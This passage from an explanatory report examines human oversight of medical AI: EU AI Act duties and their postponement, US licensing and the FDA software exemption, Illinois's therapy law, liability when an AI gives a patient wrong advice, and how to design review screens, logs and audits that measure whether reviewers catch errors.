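The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

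Article 26 covers organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk. A hospital that fails in these duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*.

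Neither article requires a professional to approve each medical output. Article 14 contains a strict review rule, but it applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The lawmakers could have written a similar rule for diagnoses but didn't. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 makes the human a switch, who can stop the system, rather than a gate. A hospital could probably let software clear normal chest X-rays on its own, as long as trained staff monitored it and could overrule it.

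The two articles address most of the reasons review becomes a formality. Reviewers must have authority, and the system must give them the information they need to interpret its output. But neither article says how much time reviewers must have. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time for each case, but a hospital that gives a well-trained radiologist twenty seconds per case doesn't obviously break the rule.

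The duty about automation bias also seems weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on makers, does not properly address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A maker might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, but in Vicente and Matute's experiments, general warnings reduced the problem only a little.

### Duties that do not apply yet

Hospitals don't have to follow these rules yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them:

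| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by the timeline's last update in October 2026. Hospitals may also need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

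Even in 2028, many systems will be exempt from the new duties. A maker that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting these duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The effect of this exemption will depend on whether regulators treat a retrained algorithm as a significant change.

The oversight duties may never apply directly to medical devices. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed moving devices to another part of the Act in December 2025. Products in that part are exempt from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26. The EU expects the separate laws on those products to adopt requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15, which would cover design for oversight. Article 26 is not among them, so the hospital's duty to appoint competent people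 with real authority could be lost. The European Parliament was due to vote on the wider reform of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Licences in the United States

American states decide who may practise medicine, and an AI can't hold a licence. A company that lets an AI diagnose or prescribe alone therefore risks breaking the law, which is why Doctronic needed Utah to agree not to enforce some of the state's licensing rules. The risk is lower if a licensed doctor approves each decision.

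Licensing law is why a doctor's name is on the prescription, but it doesn't set a minimum time for reading the case. A medical board can discipline a doctor who approves prescriptions carelessly, usually after a complaint.

Some politicians want to let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor. The Healthy Technology Act, which Congressman David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would create a permanent route to AI prescribing, unlike Utah's pilots, which rely on temporary agreements with individual companies.

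### Software that a doctor can check

Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the FDA's rules for medical devices. The FDA (2026) restated the conditions in guidance it issued in January. To be exempt, software must meet all four:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
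3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, instead of relying mainly on them.

The fourth condition treats a doctor's judgement as a substitute for regulation, but it only requires the software to make that judgement possible. A program that shows its reasons and sources can qualify even if the doctor never reads them. Doctors who do read an explanation often still fail to notice that the AI is wrong, so the exemption depends on a weak safeguard.

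The FDA's new guidance keeps the same legal framework, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). However, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will not enforce device rules on some software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance had favoured software that offered doctors a list of options. The change may weaken review less than it appears to, even though a list seems to leave doctors more freedom. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, ranked lists misled radiologists more than single diagnoses did.

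The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, because the third condition requires a health professional. CITI Program, which provides research training, describes software for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". If Ruth's doctor typed her symptoms into a program that explained its suggestions, the program might be exempt, but it would probably be a device if Ruth used it herself. An AI that analysed her photo would fail the first condition whoever used it.

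Much of the advice patients get comes from products outside these rules, because whether software counts as a device depends largely on its maker's intended use. AI companies present their assistants as wellness tools and state in their terms that the assistants don't give medical advice, according to The Medical Republic's *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?*, by the head of Healthdirect Australia, a public health information service. A general chatbot and a diagnostic app could give Ruth the same wrong answer, but perhaps only the app's maker would have needed the FDA's permission.

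### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois has gone further than most states by requiring review by statute, through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public in Illinois, including therapy offered through AI. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and tasks such as keeping notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it to record or transcribe a session.

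The act treats different uses of AI differently:

| Use of AI in therapy | Is it legal? |
|---|---|
| Drafting treatment plans or recommendations | Only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | No |
| Communicating with clients therapeutically | No |
| Detecting clients' emotions or mental states | No |

The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy are exempt.

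Professional review therefore makes only the first use legal. A company couldn't run a therapy chatbot even if a psychologist read the transcripts every evening, because the chatbot would still be communicating with clients. The ban makes sense if the main danger is what an AI may say to someone in a crisis, since a psychologist who reads the conversation hours later can't undo what the AI said. But the ban also stops a service from showing that closely supervised AI therapy is safe.

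The law may also lead people to use tools with fewer safeguards. A woman who can't find a therapist can still talk to a general chatbot about her depression, as long as the company doesn't present it as therapy. But she loses access to a specialised product, which might have been better or worse at recognising a crisis.

Other states have chosen narrower rules. Nevada passed a law in 2025 that forbids companies to offer AI that provides mental health care as a licensed professional would, with penalties of up to $15,000. Laws in California and Texas that took effect on 1 January 2026 deal mainly with disclosure. California's bars AI products from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice when none is, and Texas's requires health providers to tell patients when their care involves AI. Neither law would have stopped the wrong answer from reaching Ruth, but California's might have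 kept her from thinking a doctor had approved it.

### One wrong answer, three arrangements

Suppose the AI tells Ruth to use ringworm cream, and untreated Lyme disease damages her heart. To win a negligence claim, she generally has to show that a person or organisation owed her a duty of care and was less careful than the law requires, and that this lack of care caused the damage. In a product liability claim, she has to show that a defect in the product caused it. The table shows where her claim would probably be strongest, though the details differ between countries and states.

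| | Doctor | Clinic | Maker of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory review** | Strong claim if a careful doctor would have noticed the camping trip | Often liable for a doctor it employs, and for allowing too little time | Possible, but the maker will blame the doctor |
| **Sampled review, Ruth's case unread** | Weak, because the doctor never saw her case | Strong if it was careless to leave cases like hers unread | Stronger than under mandatory review |
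| **AI-only operation** | No reviewing doctor to sue | Strong if it offered the AI without testing it properly | Often the only target if Ruth used the AI directly |

Under mandatory review, the doctor's approval gives Ruth someone to sue who probably has insurance. It also helps the maker, which can argue that it supplied a tool for professionals and that the doctor should have caught the mistake. American makers of drugs and devices often have a similar defence if they adequately warned the doctor.

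When a clinic reviews only a sample of transcripts, attention shifts to the clinic's decisions. If the clinic read 50 of every 1,000 transcripts and found nothing worrying, it can argue that it acted reasonably. But if those 50 included two missed cases of Lyme disease and the clinic changed nothing, its records could become Ruth's best evidence. A clinic that samples cases therefore in practice takes on a duty to act on what it finds.

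When AI gives health advice without professional review, the company's terms may be the first obstacle to seeking compensation. The Medical Republic reports that OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability to $100 and Google to $500. Courts may not uphold such limits, especially for physical injury, but the limits can discourage people from making a claim.

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against makers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract. Madeira and colleagues explain that courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

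The directive doesn't help patients if the product worked as it should but the hospital used it badly, for example by giving staff no training. The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help patients with claims based on fault, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because there was no prospect of agreement, so these patients still depend on national law. A hospital can comply with the AI Act and still give negligent care, so compliance wouldn't settle their claims.

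### What courts have decided

Courts have much experience with negligent doctors and defective devices, but little with doctors who approve an AI's answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a passenger, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

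These cases suggest a company can't avoid responsibility just by blaming the software, and that a court may treat a chatbot as a product. Neither case involved a professional reviewer. There is still no settled rule on how carefully a doctor must check an AI's answer, or on how to divide damages when both the AI and the doctor made a mistake.

Doctors could also face claims for rejecting good AI advice. Madeira and colleagues point out that if a psychiatrist departs from an AI's recommendation and the patient comes to harm, a court may have to decide whether the psychiatrist used sound judgement or was negligent. As AI improves, patients may also sue doctors for not using it. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which an AI tool is so well tested and widely available that the law can reasonably expect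 doctors to consider it.

### Does the reviewer mainly absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Madeira and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in psychiatry, where the clinician remains liable while the AI's output increasingly shapes the decision.

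We can estimate the scale of this problem from the figures in earlier sections. A doctor who reviews 10 answers an hour for 1,600 hours a year approves or corrects 16,000 answers. If 4% of the AI's answers are wrong, the doctor sees 640 wrong answers a year. If the doctor catches 42% of them, as the clinicians in Kenya did with harmful advice, about 370 still go out with the doctor's approval. Most will probably do little harm, but the doctor can't know which will lead to a lawsuit.

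This can make review worse as well as unfair. Madeira and colleagues cite an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists in which most reported practising defensively because of legal pressure. A reviewer under the same pressure might send every rash to a dermatologist, which would protect the reviewer but lengthen the queue. A maker that expects doctors to take the blame also has less reason to fix its AI.

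The main reply is that patients need someone who must answer to them. Ruth can ask a named doctor for an explanation, complain to a licensing board, and claim against the doctor's insurance. Without a reviewer, she may be able to claim only against a company in another country, with liability limited to $100. Reviewers may also be more careful if they can be blamed for mistakes.

This reply is convincing when the doctor had a fair chance to catch the mistake. Holding the doctor responsible is reasonable if the camping trip was in the conversation and the doctor had time to read it. The reply is much less convincing when the error was practically impossible to catch. Courts normally judge negligence by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation. If such a doctor would also have missed the error, Ruth's claim against the reviewer should fail, and she would get no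 money from the person whose name was supposed to protect her. If the court held the reviewer liable anyway, it would be blaming the reviewer unfairly.

The law can give patients a remedy without holding the reviewer liable. It could hold the clinic responsible for the workload it sets and the AI's maker responsible for defects, and require both to carry insurance. Madeira and colleagues propose roughly this division, based on who controlled the risk and could have prevented the harm. A named person could still be accountable, but that person might be the medical director who decided that six minutes per case was enough. Illinois's law instead makes therapists who use an AI fully responsible for its outputs, even though they didn't design it and may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

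## How should a review workflow be built?

Holding doctors responsible for an AI's mistakes is fair only if they had a real chance to catch them. Two critiques from 2026 argue that health services often don't give them that chance. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, summarises an article in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that human oversight "functions more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They think pressure at work keeps clinicians from questioning an AI's output properly, and that a single reviewer can easily overlook harms to particular groups of patients. In *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon objects that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it assumes doctors can reliably catch a complex system's errors while looking after their patients.

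Review is more than symbolic in some services. The Kenyan clinicians kept 42% of the AI's harmful recommendations out of the record, which is a real benefit, but the rest were recorded.

The critics also disagree about the remedy. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability to the organisations that design and use AI, and to let communities suspend harmful systems. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price wants hospitals to give reviewing clinicians limited, clearly defined roles for now. In the long run, he wants regulators to test whether AI works safely with little clinical oversight, and experts to audit random samples. Others want to keep the reviewer and improve the reviewer's working conditions.

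### What a reviewer needs

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene.

It would help Ruth's doctor to know that this AI often doesn't ask about travel, but the doctor doesn't need to know how a neural network works. The doctor also needs enough time to read the conversation and permission to reject the ringworm answer without asking a manager. The doctor must be able to phone Ruth too, because otherwise they can't find out whether a tick bit her.

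Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor checking one X-ray at a time could hardly have noticed this. Makers also leave out information that reviewers need. They disclosed the racial make-up of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

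Tambone and colleagues make the organisation responsible for these conditions, along with training, audits and a way to escalate cases. That seems right, since a doctor can't add four minutes to each case by being more conscientious. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee better answers. Doctors reviewing g-AMIE's work could edit or reject anything, yet their edits did not reliably improve its diagnoses.

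### Intake and routing

Review can fail before the reviewer opens the case, because an AI's accuracy can depend on who collects its data. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI-equipped ultrasound machine. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely.

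A service should therefore check the input first. Ruth's app could reject a blurred photo and ask her to take another. The service should also ask every question that the routing rule depends on, and record "not asked" separately from "no". If the rule sends possible tick bites to a doctor, a missing answer about travel should also send the case to a doctor. Otherwise, a case can bypass review because the AI didn't ask a question.

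The rule should also send the doctor a few randomly chosen cases that it would normally release unread. These show how often the AI is wrong when nothing looks suspicious. If the screen doesn't show why each case was sent, the doctor also can't assume that every case is difficult.

### What the reviewer sees

Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE's review screen with help from 10 outpatient doctors, who had between six and more than 30 years' experience. In hour-long video calls, each doctor was first asked how they made decisions, then had 20 minutes to design their own screen. All the doctors wanted the standard four-part note, the ability to edit it, and access to the AI's conversation with the patient.

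The finished screen shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit every part of the note and the message. At the bottom, the doctor either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

There is fairly good evidence that having the transcript beside the note helps reviewers catch invented facts. g-AMIE's reviewers consistently corrected invented details. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A reviewer who has to search 60 messages for a temperature reading may not check it.

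A service can go further and link each claim to its source. NYU Langone, a New York health system, tested AI summaries of 100 hospital stays. Junior doctors edited the AI's drafts less than drafts written by physicians, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI's drafts, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. NYU Langone linked every fact in the summaries to the original clinical note only after the study, so the results don't show whether the links work.

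Links to sources don't reveal omissions, because every sentence in an incomplete note could still have a valid source. In one case, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The screen could also list symptoms and events from the transcript that the note doesn't mention, such as Ruth's camping trip. This idea is untested, and another AI would probably have to make the list and would omit things too.

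General explanations of the AI's reasoning should get less space on the screen. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, and 24 of them found that explanations had a positive effect on it. Only six studies measured safety. Two found an improvement, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect.

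### Asking for the doctor's own view first

g-AMIE's screen shows the AI's diagnosis from the start, which invites automation bias. A service could instead show Ruth's doctor only the conversation and photo, and reveal the AI's assessment once the doctor has entered a likely diagnosis and how urgent it is.

Some evidence supports having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. People who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, including physicians. But the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, so more deference didn't necessarily mean many more mistakes.

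Other results are less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. The AI gave its opinion either before or after the clinician, then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, but the difference was not significant. AI Watchdog also cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which none of three ways of making people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced bias.

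Reviewers may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that reduce overreliance most are often the ones people find most frustrating. The extra step makes patients wait longer, too. In the earlier queue example with eight cases an hour, adding one minute to each six-minute review would raise the average time to clear a case from 30 minutes to 105.

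For high-risk cases and a random sample of the rest, it therefore makes sense to require doctors to record their own view before they see the AI's advice. The sample is worth the time even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it lets the service measure how often the AI changes a doctor's mind for the worse.

### Making it practical to disagree

After the study, Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the doctors who had used g-AMIE's screen. They liked the familiar layout but found editing mentally demanding, often because they felt the text had to suit patients, other clinicians and billing at once. The AI often wrote the patient's history as one long paragraph, which they wanted broken into bullet points so they could read it faster. They also wanted options such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or arranging emergency care, in addition to sending the message or requesting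 a follow-up.

These choices would give reviewers practical ways to intervene. If Ruth's doctor can only send the message or book an appointment for Thursday, a small doubt about ticks may not seem worth three days' delay. A two-minute phone call could settle it. Doctors in the interviews wanted these options, but the interviews don't show that they would have made better decisions with them.

The screen should also make disagreeing with the AI about as easy as agreeing with it. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, overriding the AI takes far more work than agreeing. A service could ask for one line of reasoning in both cases. It could also add a separate field for urgency, because a doctor who agrees with a diagnosis can easily overlook bad advice about how long to wait.

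A second reader can settle some disagreements between the first reviewer and the AI. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, which sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. They also cite research in which using several readers made radiology more accurate but considerably increased the workload. The second reader should see the two answers without knowing which came from the AI. A second reader protects patients when the first reviewer wrongly changes the AI's answer, but not when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake.

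All of these steps take time, so the service needs to limit how many cases each doctor reviews per hour and per shift to prevent nominal review. The alert studies that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite support a limit indirectly, since they found that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the number of repeated ones grows. Those studies don't show what the right limit is for reviewing chatbot advice, so a service should start low and check whether the catch rate falls towards the end of a shift.

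### When no reviewer is free

A limit on workload means some cases will wait, and the service must decide in advance what happens to those that wait too long. At Mo, a chat service from the French company Alan, a general practitioner must rate each of the AI's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. Patients choose whether to use the service, and it excludes high-risk conversations. A deadline like this works only if enough doctors are on duty.

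If the deadline passes, the service shouldn't simply release the AI's answer. It could instead use a fixed message to tell Ruth that no doctor has looked at her case yet and give her a list of warning signs and places where she can be seen in person. Doctors can check this message once, in advance, because it doesn't depend on the AI's diagnosis. Urgent advice, such as "Go to the emergency department now", should go out immediately, and a doctor should read the case as soon as possible afterwards.

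This fallback keeps patients from waiting indefinitely or receiving an unchecked answer without being told it is unchecked. It is a sensible precaution, but no trial has tested it. A service that sends the fixed message to a third of its patients needs more reviewers.

### What patients should be told

Patients need to know what kind of check their own case received. A label such as "clinician-supervised" could describe a service where a doctor reads every case or one where a doctor reads 50 in every 1,000. Ruth could reasonably take the label to mean that a doctor had looked at her rash.

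| What happened | What Ruth should be told |
|---|---|
| A doctor checked the answer first | Who checked it, and that the doctor saw her photo and conversation but did not examine her |
| A doctor will check it later | That nobody has checked it yet, when someone will, and how she will hear about a correction |
| The service checks only a sample | That no professional has checked her answer |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that patients should be able to tell an AI's estimate from the clinician's recommendation. For example, if the AI put the chance of Lyme disease at 20% and the doctor decided to treat it anyway, the message should attribute the estimate to the AI and the treatment decision to the doctor.

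*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says patients should also know who is accountable for the decision and be able to ask a person to reconsider it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* proposes letting patients decline AI where possible, but notes that this right means little without a reasonable alternative. Ruth, for example, has little choice if her only other option is a three-week wait.

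These proposals rest mainly on patients' rights. Honest labels could also make optional review work better, since a patient who knows that nobody has checked the answer has more reason to ask for a doctor. But they could frighten people away from good advice, so a service should test its wording on patients before relying on it.

### What to log

To find out whether review is working, a service needs to record four things about a case:

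1. The reviewer's first view, entered before seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI's output, with the software version and the reason the case went to review.
3. The final decision, the time it took, and the reason for any change.
4. The outcome, meaning the patient's later diagnosis or, if no test can settle it, the judgement of independent experts.

Li and Wang recommend recording the first view, the AI's result and the final decision, and looking for changes from right to wrong as well as helpful corrections. The outcome is what shows which changes were which. Here is an invented log of 1,000 cases:

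| Reviewer's first view | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 718 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 155 | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The AI was wrong in 100 cases, and the final answer was right in 55 of them, so the catch rate is 55%. It was right in 900 cases, and the final answer was wrong in 27 of those, so the wrong-change rate is 3%. Review reduced errors from 100 to 72.

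The doctor's first view helps explain the remaining errors. In 20 cases, the doctor dropped a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one, which suggests automation bias. In 25 others, the doctor started with a wrong answer, and the final answer was still wrong even though the AI was right. More warnings about AI errors might reduce the first problem but make the second worse. In the last row, both were wrong at first, and the doctor probably needed new information, such as from a phone call to the patient.

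If the doctor in the log approved all 45 of the AI's uncorrected errors unchanged, then the doctor changed 82 answers, 55 for the better and 27 for the worse. A second reader who checked only those 82 could undo the 27 bad changes but would not see the 45 errors the doctor missed.

The reasons reviewers change their assessments can also be informative. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's result. Some changed the rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, which a log of final diagnoses alone would not show.

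### Random audits and planted errors

The patient's outcome is the hardest part of the log to fill in, because patients who get better or go elsewhere may never report back. A service therefore has to contact a random sample of patients and have experts reread their cases. The sample must include cases where a doctor approved the answer and cases where nobody reviewed it, because errors in them would otherwise go unnoticed.

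Sampling changed and approved answers at different rates can badly distort the catch rate. Suppose auditors check every answer the doctor changed but only one in ten that the doctor approved. In the example, they would find all 55 corrected errors but only four or five of the 45 missed ones. Without adjustment, the catch rate would appear to be about 92% instead of 55%. Counting each approved case in the sample ten times corrects for this.

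Audits also need many cases when the AI is usually right. If it errs 4% of the time, 1,000 audited cases contain only about 40 errors. If reviewers catch half of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

A service can get the same precision faster by planting 40 cases with known errors among the real ones. This addresses the risk that reviewers who rarely see errors will stop looking for them without anyone noticing. Researchers have used planted errors mostly in experiments, to measure how many errors reviewers catch, so it's less clear whether planting them in daily work would keep doctors alert. The cases should include omissions and bad advice about urgency as well as invented facts, preferably copied from mistakes the AI has made. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, and the software must make it impossible for a planted prescription to reach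 a pharmacy.

### When to return to full review

A service that has reduced review needs rules for restoring it. The clearest reason to restore it is a new version of the AI, because the old version's record may no longer apply. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of radiology AI devices in the United States in which 44.9% had received software updates. Before switching, a service can run the new version on logged cases with known outcomes. After the switch, doctors can review every new case until there is enough evidence to stop.

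Performance can also change when the software doesn't. A risk model used across the American veterans' health system raised more false alarms over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore recommend setting limits in advance for problems such as growing errors in one group of patients, reviewers accepting too much wrong advice, long delays and serious harm. They give no universal numbers and say their safeguards still need testing.

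A service can choose how many errors should trigger full review by working out how often that limit would cause a false alarm. Suppose auditors check 200 random answers a month and the AI normally errs in 4% of cases, or eight of the 200. If the limit is 15 errors, an unchanged AI would reach it by chance about once in five years. If the error rate doubled, the AI would reach it in about two months out of three. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

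*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also recommends tracking how often people override the AI. A drop in overrides could mean that the AI has improved or that doctors have stopped checking. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. If doctors still catch as many of them as before, the AI has probably improved.

Returning to full review also takes staff that the service may no longer have. In the queue example, reviewing every case instead of only the flagged fifth raises the average time from about seven minutes to two hours, so reviewers are again under pressure to skim just when the AI has become less reliable. A service without spare reviewers should go back to the previous version of the AI or accept fewer patients until it has found the problem.
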